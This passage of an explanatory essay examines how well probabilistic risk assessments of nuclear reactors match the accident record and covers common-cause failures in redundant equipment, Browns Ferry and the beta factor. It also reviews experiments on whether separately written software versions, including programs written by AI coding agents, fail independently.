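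American reactors, which the study was meant to represent, had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s with one core melt. If the study's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 18 per cent. One melt does not refute the study, but it would also be an unsurprising result if the true frequency were five or ten times higher.

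A single plant's record is even less informative. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the frequency is meant to indicate how long a reactor will run before an event it has never had. Over 40 years, a reactor with a frequency of one in 20,000 a year has a 0.2 per cent chance of core damage. If the estimate is ten times too low, the chance is still only 2 per cent, so almost every owner would see no core damage in either case.

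### How large is the gap?

In some published comparisons, the accident rate from past events is far higher than the rate from PRAs. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, contrast a rate of 10^-4 per reactor-year from past events with one of 10^-6 from PRAs. For 400 reactors, the first rate means a major accident every 25 years on average, and the second means one every 2,500 years.

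The gap is much smaller for core damage in existing reactors. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses cautious PRA values of 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage and 10^-5 for a large early release. Over 15,000 reactor-years, these values imply an average of 1.5 core damage accidents and 0.15 large releases. The chance of three or more core damage accidents would then be 19 per cent, so the record hardly contradicts the core damage estimate. The chance of two or more large releases, as happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima, would be only 1 per cent. The record therefore casts more doubt on estimates of whether radioactivity is contained than on estimates of core damage. This result depends on including Chernobyl, which had no Western-style containment building. Among light-water reactors alone, the chance of at least one large release is about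 11 per cent.

Lelieveld and colleagues concentrated on large releases. They counted four reactors in 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 3,625, and lowered the rate to one in 5,000 because the count came so soon after an accident. They compared this with a simple calculation in an appendix to the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, which multiplied a core melt probability of one in 10,000 by a one in 100 chance that containment fails. Their estimate is twice the NRC's figure for core melts but 200 times its figure for releases. The one in 100 is easy to criticize, though, because in its later two-reactor study the NRC itself expected the containment to fail eventually in most core damage accidents.

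In a published comment, Seibert, Arnold and colleagues (2012) objected that two or four events are too few to give a reliable frequency and that the frequency differs between reactors. They also noted that Chernobyl began with a surge of power, not a typical core melt. Four independent events give a 95 per cent range for the rate of about one in 13,000 to one in 1,400 per reactor-year, and two give a range of about one in 60,000 to one in 2,000. Seibert and colleagues nevertheless accepted that the record gives grounds to question PRA estimates of large releases.

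### Estimates that the record can refute

Raju tested much lower figures. The French manufacturer Areva claimed a core damage frequency of 7.08 × 10^-7 per reactor-year for its new EPR, and Westinghouse claimed 5.09 × 10^-7 for its AP1000. Officials of India's state nuclear company claimed 10^-7 for Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju began by treating all accident rates as equally plausible and used Bayes' theorem to update on the record. If n accidents have occurred in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is below a very small value λ is approximately:

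(λT)^(n+1) / (n+1)!

For the EPR, λT is 0.011. Even with Fukushima counted once, so that n is six, the probability is about 3 × 10^-18. Raju then let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50, and still got only 10^-11. (He dates Three Mile Island two years early, but this hardly matters.)

This rules out the idea that the world's reactors as a group were ever as safe as the EPR is supposed to be, but not Areva's claim about the EPR itself, because none of the accidents happened at one. The claimed frequency is about 560 times lower than the fleet's observed rate, and Raju's limit of 50 on the improvement makes a change of that size very unlikely before the calculation uses any data. It is reasonable to ask what evidence supports a 560-fold improvement, but accidents at older reactors cannot show whether the EPR achieves it. Raju therefore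 goes too far in concluding more broadly that the record shows PRA's methodology to be seriously flawed.

Raju's second argument concerns the cost of insurance. Under India's liability law, a reactor supplier could owe at most about 25 billion rupees after an accident. At a frequency of 10^-7 a year, fair insurance against that would cost 2,500 rupees a year, a trivial sum for a power station. Suppliers still refused to accept the liability, and Raju infers that they do not believe their own accident estimates. He acknowledges that they may also have feared that a court or a future government would ignore the cap, but replies that even a much larger liability would be cheap to insure if accidents were that rare. The argument resembles John Palfrey's 1965 complaint about the AEC.

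Counting works much better when the product has its own record. Raju mentions Boeing's estimate that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in ten million flight hours. They did so twice in the first 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of that would have been about one in 74,000.

### Are reactors getting safer?

A long-run average is a poor guide to the present if the accident rate has changed. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from experience, depending on which of two accident lists they used. They warned that more than one core melt could occur in the next decade. None did, but at their rate a fleet of 440 reactors would have about a 30 per cent chance of a decade without one, so this is only weak evidence against their estimate.

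Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, counted every event at a nuclear facility that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. This gave them 174 events, many more than core melts alone, with costs adjusted to 2013 dollars and $6 million added for each death. The rate of events costing over $20 million fell substantially from the 1970s, then levelled off after Chernobyl at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor-year, or about one a year worldwide. This is better evidence of learning than a handful of core melts, but most of the events were lesser accidents, which may have different causes.

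Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost of the accidents. For events after 1980, the frequency of a loss greater than x was roughly proportional to x^(−0.55). A loss ten times as large was therefore only about 3.5 times rarer, a much slower decline than F. R. Farmer's limit line required. If that pattern continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite. With losses capped at the cost of Fukushima, the expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year, but with a cap ten times higher it is $5.5 billion. The estimate therefore depends on the assumed maximum loss, which no data can yet establish.

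Wheatley and colleagues also calculated a 50 per cent chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous" uncertainty. That figure used the higher accident rate and an even greater share of extreme losses. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), an update with 216 events, gave a range of 60 to 150 years. Dollar losses do not directly test a core damage frequency, because they include losses at mines and fuel factories and depend partly on how governments respond.

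Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque objected to treating accidents as independent. In *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2012), they used a moving average that gives more weight to recent years, and found that Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt in the following year tenfold. Reactors did not become ten times more dangerous in March 2011. Giving recent years more weight can detect real change sooner, but it also means a single accident can change the estimate greatly.

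Wheatley and colleagues report that PRA specialists attribute much of the gap to scope, because many PRAs cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. This explanation is fair to the analysts, but it means that nobody should present estimates from those PRAs as the risk of an accident from all causes.

### Near-accidents as data

Lewis and colleagues recommended in 1978 that the NRC make more use of operating experience. The agency responded by setting up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that completes part of the path to core damage. An analyst sets a PRA model of the plant to match the event, with the failed equipment marked as failed, and calculates the probability that everything else needed for core damage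 would also have gone wrong, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose the invented reactor with two emergency pumps loses normal cooling, and pump A fails but pump B works. Only pump B prevented core damage, so the conditional probability of damage is 0.01, the chance that pump B would also have failed. In 1,000 reactor-years, a fleet of such reactors would lose normal cooling about ten times, and a pump would fail in only about one in 50 of those events. If a pump failed in two of the ten, engineers would have good reason to doubt the pump data long before any core melted.

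Analysts can also add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the reactor-years to get a rough core damage frequency. This counts some of the risk more than once, because both a near-accident and the accident it might have become add to the total. For the invented reactor, the result would be about four times too high on average.

The first precursor report, published in 1982, covered American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It put the frequency of severe core damage at roughly one in 600 to one in 200 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The nuclear industry argued that this was far too high, partly because the report underestimated operators' ability to recover from failures. The period included the Three Mile Island accident, which had a large effect on the estimate because the record was so short.

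The programme now serves mainly to find trends and weaknesses. For the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, Hunter (2025) screened out 141 of 165 reports from plant owners and analysed the other 24. An earlier NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade. The last precursor with a probability of core damage of one in 1,000 or more was at Davis-Besse in 2002.

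In a decade with 138 precursors and no core melts, the precursors provide far more evidence about which failures recur than the absence of core melts does. They are therefore a useful check on a PRA's rankings. The NRC, for example, tracks losses of grid power and unavailable diesel generators separately. Precursors are a weaker check on the total, because the last step of each calculation still comes from a PRA. If pumps A and B share a defect, the conditional probability of 0.01 is too low for the same reason that the original estimate was.

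### Several teams, one plant

Regulators can also give the same plant to several teams and see whether their estimates agree. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, at Ispra in Italy, began organising such benchmark exercises in the early 1980s under Aniello Amendola. In the first, ten teams estimated how often the emergency feedwater system of a French reactor would fail. Their answers differed by well over a factor of ten. The spread narrowed when the teams adopted a common fault tree but kept their own failure data, so differences in both modelling and data had contributed.

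In a later exercise on human error, 15 teams from 11 countries analysed a routine test and an operating upset at a German plant. Their estimated probabilities for the same human actions differed by more than a factor of ten, even among teams that used the same method. That much disagreement can dominate a result when operator errors contribute heavily to the total, as they do in the NRC's updated model.

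The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, extended the comparison to chemical plants. Seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage facility, and the Joint Research Centre and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory compared the results. The teams' frequency estimates for the same accident could differ by orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the consequences also varied widely. To find out why, the organisers broke the calculations into small steps. They traced differences to the assumptions, the data and the calculation methods, but judged the importance of each only qualitatively.

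The teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most, despite disagreeing about how often they would happen. This supports the claim by PRA's defenders that its rankings are more reliable than its totals. Teams that ranked accidents by consequences alone, as a deterministic approach does, reached very different conclusions about which mattered. However, the comparison covered only one facility, and the teams may have agreed because they had similar training and used similar sources.

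These exercises also suggest that the uncertainty range in a published PRA may not cover the differences between teams' estimates. The range for the NRC's updated model, for example, came from one team varying the inputs to one model. A second team might well have produced a figure outside that range without making a mistake a reviewer could identify.

### Missing branches

Teams can agree in their estimates even when all of them have left out the same accident. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed participants a fault tree for a car that will not start and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Other participants saw a tree without the starting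 system, ignition and vandalism branches.

People shown the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the three branches missing from the shorter tree, and 8 per cent to "all other problems". People shown the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14 per cent there. Experienced car mechanics did somewhat better, putting 22 per cent there when they should have put 44. Asking people to think about whether the tree was complete helped only a little.

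Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants had moved the missing causes to another branch rather than forgotten them, for example by counting a starter fault as a battery problem. This probably explains part of the result. The participants also received a finished tree and worked alone for a short time, whereas PRA analysts build their own trees over months and draw on records of past accidents, so the experiment cannot show how much real PRAs omit. It is more relevant to peer reviewers, who also start from a tree that someone else has drawn. A reviewer who listed possible accidents before opening the PRA would at least make that list without being influenced by what the PRA omits.

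Participants who saw the shorter tree still ranked the remaining branches in the same order, with the battery first, the fuel system second and other engine problems third. An owner who relied on this tree would sensibly check the battery before the fuel system, but would find no prompt to check the starter, which people with the full tree considered the second most common cause.

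## Failure data on redundant equipment

Two identical pumps fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they are usually linked in other ways. They may come from the same factory, stand in the same room and depend on the same power, water and maintenance crew. Lewis and colleagues gave several examples of such links in their 1978 review of the Reactor Safety Study, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island provided more.

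| What the components share | Example |
|---|---|
| Design | At Surry, one of the two plants in the study, water would have reached the pumps of two emergency systems at a lower pressure than the manufacturer specified. |
| Manufacture | At Kahl in Germany, all the new shutdown relays had the same badly cured coating. |
| Maintenance | At Three Mile Island, valves were shut in both emergency feedwater lines, probably since a test two days earlier. |
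| Environment | Some safety equipment inside containment buildings could not withstand the steam and heat that a coolant leak would produce. |
| Support systems | At Browns Ferry in Alabama, four relief valves depended on one store of compressed air. |
| Operators | At Three Mile Island, one crew misread the water level and cut back the emergency injection. |

Independent failures give engineers some warning. If an accident requires three of them, each with a probability of one in 100, the first two will happen together about 100 times for each time all three do. Engineers can learn from the other 99 occasions. But a shared cause can produce all three failures at once, without any near-accidents beforehand.

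### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those of safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The plant had broken NRC rules for keeping such cables apart so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both a system and its backup.

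The reactor shut down, but its fuel still gave off enough heat to boil away the cooling water. With most of the emergency cooling out of action, operators turned to pumps that could deliver water only at low pressure, and they opened relief valves to keep the pressure down. Seven of the 11 valves failed early in the fire, and the operators lost control of the other four after five and a half hours. The only remaining source of water, a pump that normally served the control rod drives, was too small to cool the core for long, but workers got valves working again in time.

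People had started the fire, and they waited too long to put water on it. But Lewis and colleagues concluded that the staff's improvisation had saved the reactor.

Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to the final version of the Reactor Safety Study and estimated that it had had about a one in 300 chance of causing a core melt. One step in the calculation was the chance that the last four valves might have failed sooner, when the fuel was hotter and the water was boiling away faster. The team assumed that the valves failed at random with an average lifetime of five and a half hours, the time they had actually lasted. Under that assumption, the probability that they would have failed earlier is:

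1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 per cent

All four valves ran on compressed air from the same tank, and they failed because the operators had opened them so often that the air ran out. The failures were not random, because how long the valves lasted depended on how much air the tank held and how quickly the operators used it. Lewis and colleagues compared the team's method to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it had about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

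The reviewers declined to say whether one in 300 was too high or too low. In their view, an event is a "near miss" only if chance could have changed the outcome. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss, but a car that passes five feet away in the opposite lane is not, because its driver is steering it. They found few truly random elements at Browns Ferry. The same caution applies to the NRC's later precursor calculations.

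The fire showed how much the study's fault trees depended on cables being in the locations shown on the drawings. The study had not singled out fire as an important cause of accidents, but one fire does not prove that this was a mistake, since some unlikely event is bound to happen eventually.

### Three control rods

The study's best-known attempt to put a number on shared failures concerned a boiling-water reactor's control rods. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail to enter the core. It took the failure probability of a single rod as 10^-4 and built two simple models:

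- If the rods fail independently, the probability is 10^-4 × 10^-4 × 10^-4 = 10^-12.
- If 1 per cent of single-rod failures have a cause that disables all three, the probability is 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6.

The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9

A geometric mean is a sensible compromise if the lower figure is likely to be too low by the same factor, here a thousand, as the upper one is too high. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe this. They called the lower bound absurd, and nothing established that the upper bound was too high by the same factor. The arithmetic mean of the two figures is 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the study's answer.

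The arithmetic mean is also easier to justify. An analyst who thinks each model has an even chance of being right should weight each result by one half and add them, as Toby Ord and colleagues later did with the results of sound and unsound analyses. To get 10^-9 this way, the analyst would have to give the shared-failure model only a one in 1,000 chance of being right, and the study offered no evidence to support such high confidence that failures are independent.

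The method also overstates the benefit of extra components. With four rods instead of three, the lower bound falls to 10^-16 and the upper bound stays at 10^-6, so the geometric mean falls to 10^-11. The fourth rod appears to make the group a hundred times safer, even though it does nothing to prevent the shared failure. The team used the same method for two safety systems failing together in an earthquake, although an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once.

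For the shutdown system as a whole, the reviewers preferred an estimate the NRC staff had based on experience. The staff counted one failure, the sticky relays at Kahl, in 659 reactor-years, or 1.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year. If workers test the system monthly, a fault like this goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. The system would therefore be out of order about 6 × 10^-5 of the time, which is also its probability of failing when needed. This was four to five times the study's estimate. With six significant upsets a year, a reactor would fail to shut down about once in 3,000 years.

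The staff's figure is based on one event, so its 95 per cent range is wide, from about one-fortieth of that figure to nearly six times it. The study's estimate for the whole system lies well inside this range, so the record does not refute it. But the event was probably not a fluke, because engineers had found and corrected a similar relay problem at the Monticello plant in Minnesota before the plant started up. The record gives no support to the way the team calculated the control-rod figure.

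### The beta factor

Karl Fleming, an American reliability engineer, proposed a simpler method in the mid-1970s. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If 10 of a pump's last 100 failures had a cause that also stopped the other pump, β is 0.1. The control-rod team's assumption of 1 per cent was in effect a beta factor of 0.01.

The invented reactor with two emergency pumps shows how much difference this makes. With β at 0.1, each pump's failure probability of 0.01 divides into a shared part of 0.001 and an independent part of 0.009. Both pumps fail if the shared cause occurs or if they happen to fail separately:

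0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-3

Under full independence, the probability that both pumps fail was 10^-4. Although each pump is as reliable as before, the frequency of core damage rises in proportion, from 10^-6 to about 1.1 × 10^-5 a year, or from one accident in a million years to one in about 90,000.

The next table gives the frequency of core damage per year with more pumps, if any one pump is enough to cool the core.

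| Pumps | No shared failures | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^-6 | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 3 | 10^-8 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 4 | 10^-10 | 1.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |

If the owner assumes that the pumps fail independently, each extra pump appears to reduce the risk a hundredfold. With β at 0.1, the third pump reduces it by about 7 per cent and the fourth by almost nothing. Halving each pump's failure probability would cut the risk to a quarter if failures were independent, but only to about half with β at 0.1. The owner would do better to find out what the pumps share that could make them fail together.

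Values of β between about 0.01 and 0.1 are common. Varying β across that range changes the two-pump result more than fivefold, so without good data the result depends largely on the analyst's choice of value. The beta factor was still an improvement on the square-root method because it makes the assumption an explicit parameter, which reviewers can challenge and engineers can estimate by counting failures.

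### Larger groups and fractional failures

The beta factor works well for pairs of components but is too pessimistic for larger groups, because it treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group, whereas a real defect might disable only two pumps out of three. Later models, such as the Multiple Greek Letter model, use more parameters. In that model, β is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also affects at least one other, and γ is the probability that a cause affecting two components also affects a third. If γ is 0.5 and the invented reactor has three pumps, the probability that all three fail is about 5 × 10^-4, half of what the beta factor alone gives, so the third pump does reduce the risk.

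The alpha-factor model counts failure events rather than individual component failures. Alpha-2, for example, is the fraction of failure events in a group that disable exactly two components. If a set of paired pumps has had 100 failure events, five of which disabled both pumps, alpha-2 is 0.05. The matching beta factor is 0.095, because those five events account for ten of the 105 individual pump failures. Using alpha-2 in place of the beta factor would therefore understate the chance of losing both pumps by almost half. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that American nuclear PRAs mostly use one of these two models.

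The numbers for American plants come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes the database's history. Analysts read the failure reports that plant owners submit and look for events in which several components failed, or nearly failed, from one cause. They then judge how badly each component had deteriorated, how close together in time the failures occurred, and how likely it is that they shared a cause.

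These judgements matter because clear-cut cases are rare. Suppose one diesel generator fails to start because of dirty fuel, and a week later a mechanic finds the same dirt in the second generator, which still runs. The analyst may count this as a fraction of a shared failure. Two analysts review every event, a PRA specialist checks it for consistency, and outside experts, usually from the industry, make a final review. Ma and colleagues still acknowledge that analysts can interpret the same report differently. The estimated frequency of shared failures therefore depends partly on the analysts' judgement.

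The number of recorded events fell sharply after 1980. The 2003 edition of the estimates left out everything before 1985, later editions started from 1991 and then from 1997, and the 2020 edition uses only 2006 to 2020 (Ma and Kvarfordt 2022, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*). Dropping the early years makes sense if plants have learned from their mistakes, since old defects would make today's equipment look worse than it is. But it also leaves fewer events for estimating failures that were already rare. As of May 2024, Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* listed a revision of the 2020 edition as current.

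The laboratory now also publishes separate estimates for failures caused by components, design, environment, people and other factors. These are useful after a real event. If an inspector finds that a mechanic assembled one pump wrongly, the estimate for failures caused by people is a better guide to whether the mechanic made the same mistake on its twin than an average over all causes.

Other countries pool their records through the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange. Canadian analysts used to rely on generic data and add many of the shared failures to their fault trees by hand. *Common Cause Failure PSA Methodology Update* describes how they switched to an alpha-factor model, with data on components specific to Canadian reactors and a link to the international exchange. They tried the model on the Darlington plant in Ontario. Pooling gives analysts more events, but they must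 decide whether a defect in a foreign plant could occur in their own.

### What separation and diversity achieve

Physical separation protects redundant systems against damage confined to one place. Lewis and colleagues compare two aircraft accidents. When a baggage door failed on a DC-10, the pressure buckled the structure between the hold and the cabin, along which the hydraulic lines for the controls ran. When a Boeing 747 hit the runway lights at San Francisco, the impact disabled all but one of its hydraulic systems. The remaining system was far enough from the damage to survive, and the aircraft landed safely.

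The NRC drew a similar lesson from Browns Ferry. Its 1980 fire rule gives plant owners several ways to protect redundant cables. For example, they can separate the cables with a barrier that resists fire for three hours, or keep them at least 20 feet apart with nothing flammable in between and install fire detectors and automatic extinguishers. The rule does not depend on estimates of how often cables catch fire. Inspectors can check the distance with a tape measure, and the fire had shown that such checks are necessary.

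Putting redundant equipment in separate rooms does not protect it from a shared manufacturing defect, since two relays that tend to stick will do so wherever they are. Using different designs can help, but it protects only the parts that differ. Three Mile Island had two electric emergency feedwater pumps and one driven by steam, but closed valves blocked the water from all three.

The benefit of using different kinds of equipment is harder to establish. Analysts normally estimate shared failures for groups of similar components and often treat different kinds of pump as independent, except for dependencies they model in the fault tree. This assumes that diversity prevents nearly all shared failures. The databases provide little evidence to test that assumption because they mainly record failures within groups of similar equipment.

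IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, is more cautious. Engineers score a system on a checklist that includes separation, diversity and staff training, and a higher score earns a lower beta factor. The value ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent for control logic and from 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and valves. The checklist's main advantage is that engineers cannot claim a beta factor of zero. The points reflect engineering judgement, so the resulting beta factor is also a judgement rather than a measurement.

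### Where the data run out

Some ordinary equipment has almost no failure data. Only five American pressurised-water reactors have two or more steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which gives at most 75 reactor-years of experience between 2006 and 2020. Ma and Kvarfordt found no shared failures in that time and at most one independent failure. The published estimates for these pumps are therefore the same as, or close to, the starting values that analysts took from other equipment. The first release of the 2020 edition mistakenly included plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible.

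Large groups of components are also hard to assess because most records come from small groups. Analysts have to guess what a defect that disabled two components out of two would have done in a group of eight. They use a factor called rho, the probability that the cause would have disabled each additional component. Earlier guidance allowed values up to 0.85, but the 2003 edition called that very conservative and lowered the limit to 0.5. At 0.85, the defect would disable all six additional components about 38 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time. Changing rho from 0.85 to 0.5 therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of 24, and Ma and colleagues note that some specialists doubt whether analysts should scale up the data like this at all. The difficulty is greatest for very large groups, such as the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry.

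External events such as earthquakes and floods are too rare to count in this way. Nobody could have foreseen the tsunami at Fukushima from any plausible beta factor for diesel generators estimated from dirty fuel and faulty maintenance. Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing with such causes one at a time. They listed eight, including fire, earthquakes, floods, tornadoes, sabotage and human error, and argued that the best protection was to prevent or withstand each of them, because most of the important causes were already known. This is good advice for fires and floods, which engineers can plan for without knowing their exact frequency. It helps less with a defect like the relay coating at Kahl, which nobody would have anticipated before the relays stuck.

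Digital controls are the hardest case. The NRC's 2020 edition covers components such as pumps, valves, batteries, circuit breakers and water strainers, but not digital controllers. Software does not wear out, and identical copies of a program usually make the same mistake when given the same input, so a second copy offers little protection against a programming error. Under a 1993 policy, the NRC has expected owners to provide a different means of protection wherever a shared software fault could disable a digital safety system. In 2023 the commissioners also allowed owners to justify other arrangements with a risk assessment, although there is far too little operating experience to estimate how often such faults occur.

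## Experiments on whether software and learned systems fail independently

A second copy of a program repeats the mistakes of the first, so software engineers have tried having separate teams write the same program from scratch. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority answer. The method is borrowed from redundant hardware and assumes that the versions fail independently. But *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy may not protect against design faults as it does against wear.

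By the mid-1980s Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Comparing two programs catches a mistake in one of them but not a mistake that both make.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program used radar data and a good deal of geometry to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with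 each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

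The published counts also show that redundancy still improved reliability, though much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average pair failed together on about 13, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When one version failed, another therefore had about a 2 per cent chance of failing too. This corresponds to a beta factor of 0.02, within the usual range for hardware. A majority vote among three versions would have failed on at most 37 inputs in a million on average, 19 times better than a single version. With independent failures, it would have been over 600 times better.

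Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either zero or 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge rather than the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

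The experiment covered one problem, the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment so strongly that the two researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had not claimed that the method was useless, but had concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than the theory predicts and that designers of systems on which lives depend should wait for more evidence.

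### Why people working separately fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let t be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on that input with probability t². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

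E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much t differs between inputs. The first term is the value independence would give. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So on average, separate development can never do better than independence and will normally do worse, even if the teams never communicate.

The effect can be very large. Suppose programs fail on 1 per cent of inputs on average, but nearly all the failures come from a hard 1 per cent of inputs, on which programs fail 90 per cent of the time. Two programs then fail together on about 0.01 × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, of inputs. This is 81 times the 0.01 per cent expected if they failed independently, and adding the second program removes only about a fifth of the failures. The same arithmetic applies to the invented reactor's two pumps of one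 model, which failed together more often because they shared an uncertain failure rate.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own failure probability for each input. The probability that both programs fail becomes:

E[t₁t₂] = E[t₁]E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

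The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose method 1 fails on 1.8 per cent of one half of the inputs and 0.2 per cent of the other half, and method 2 does the reverse. Each fails on 1 per cent overall, but they fail together on only 0.0036 per cent, about a third of the independent figure. Forced diversity can therefore, in principle, produce fewer joint failures than independence would. One method has to be strong where the other is weak; it is not enough for them to differ, as *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) seems to suggest when it applies the model to neural networks.

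*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) says there is little experimental evidence that engineers can make programs fail independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in 27 programs and concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to prevent shared failures.

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have made it easy to try larger differences between versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to five agent systems running 23 language models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

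Using another programming language or agent system did not prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The proportion of pairs with identical failures was 65 per cent when both versions came from the same agent system and 55 per cent when they came from different ones. Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains the triangle.

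Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. Most of this gain comes from outvoting one very bad version, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, single versions would average about 173 failures. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 per cent never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 inputs each, almost always because of the shared mistake. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program but does not help when two of the three make the same mistake.

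### Why testing cannot settle it

A regulator could ignore these theories and test the complete system only if the tolerable failure rate were high enough. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the same rule as for reactor-years, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years on one machine.

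Redundancy could shorten the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate, but the tester must also show that the systems fail independently. If they do, two systems that each fail less than once in about 32,000 hours fail together less than once in a billion hours, and testing each one takes only about 11 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace an experiment. In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing.

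Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, worked out the difficulty for self-driving cars. If two systems each fail with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with a probability of about:

ρp + p²

The correlation ρ is 0 for independent failures and 1 for systems that always fail together, so it serves much the same purpose here as the beta factor. If p is one in 10,000, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

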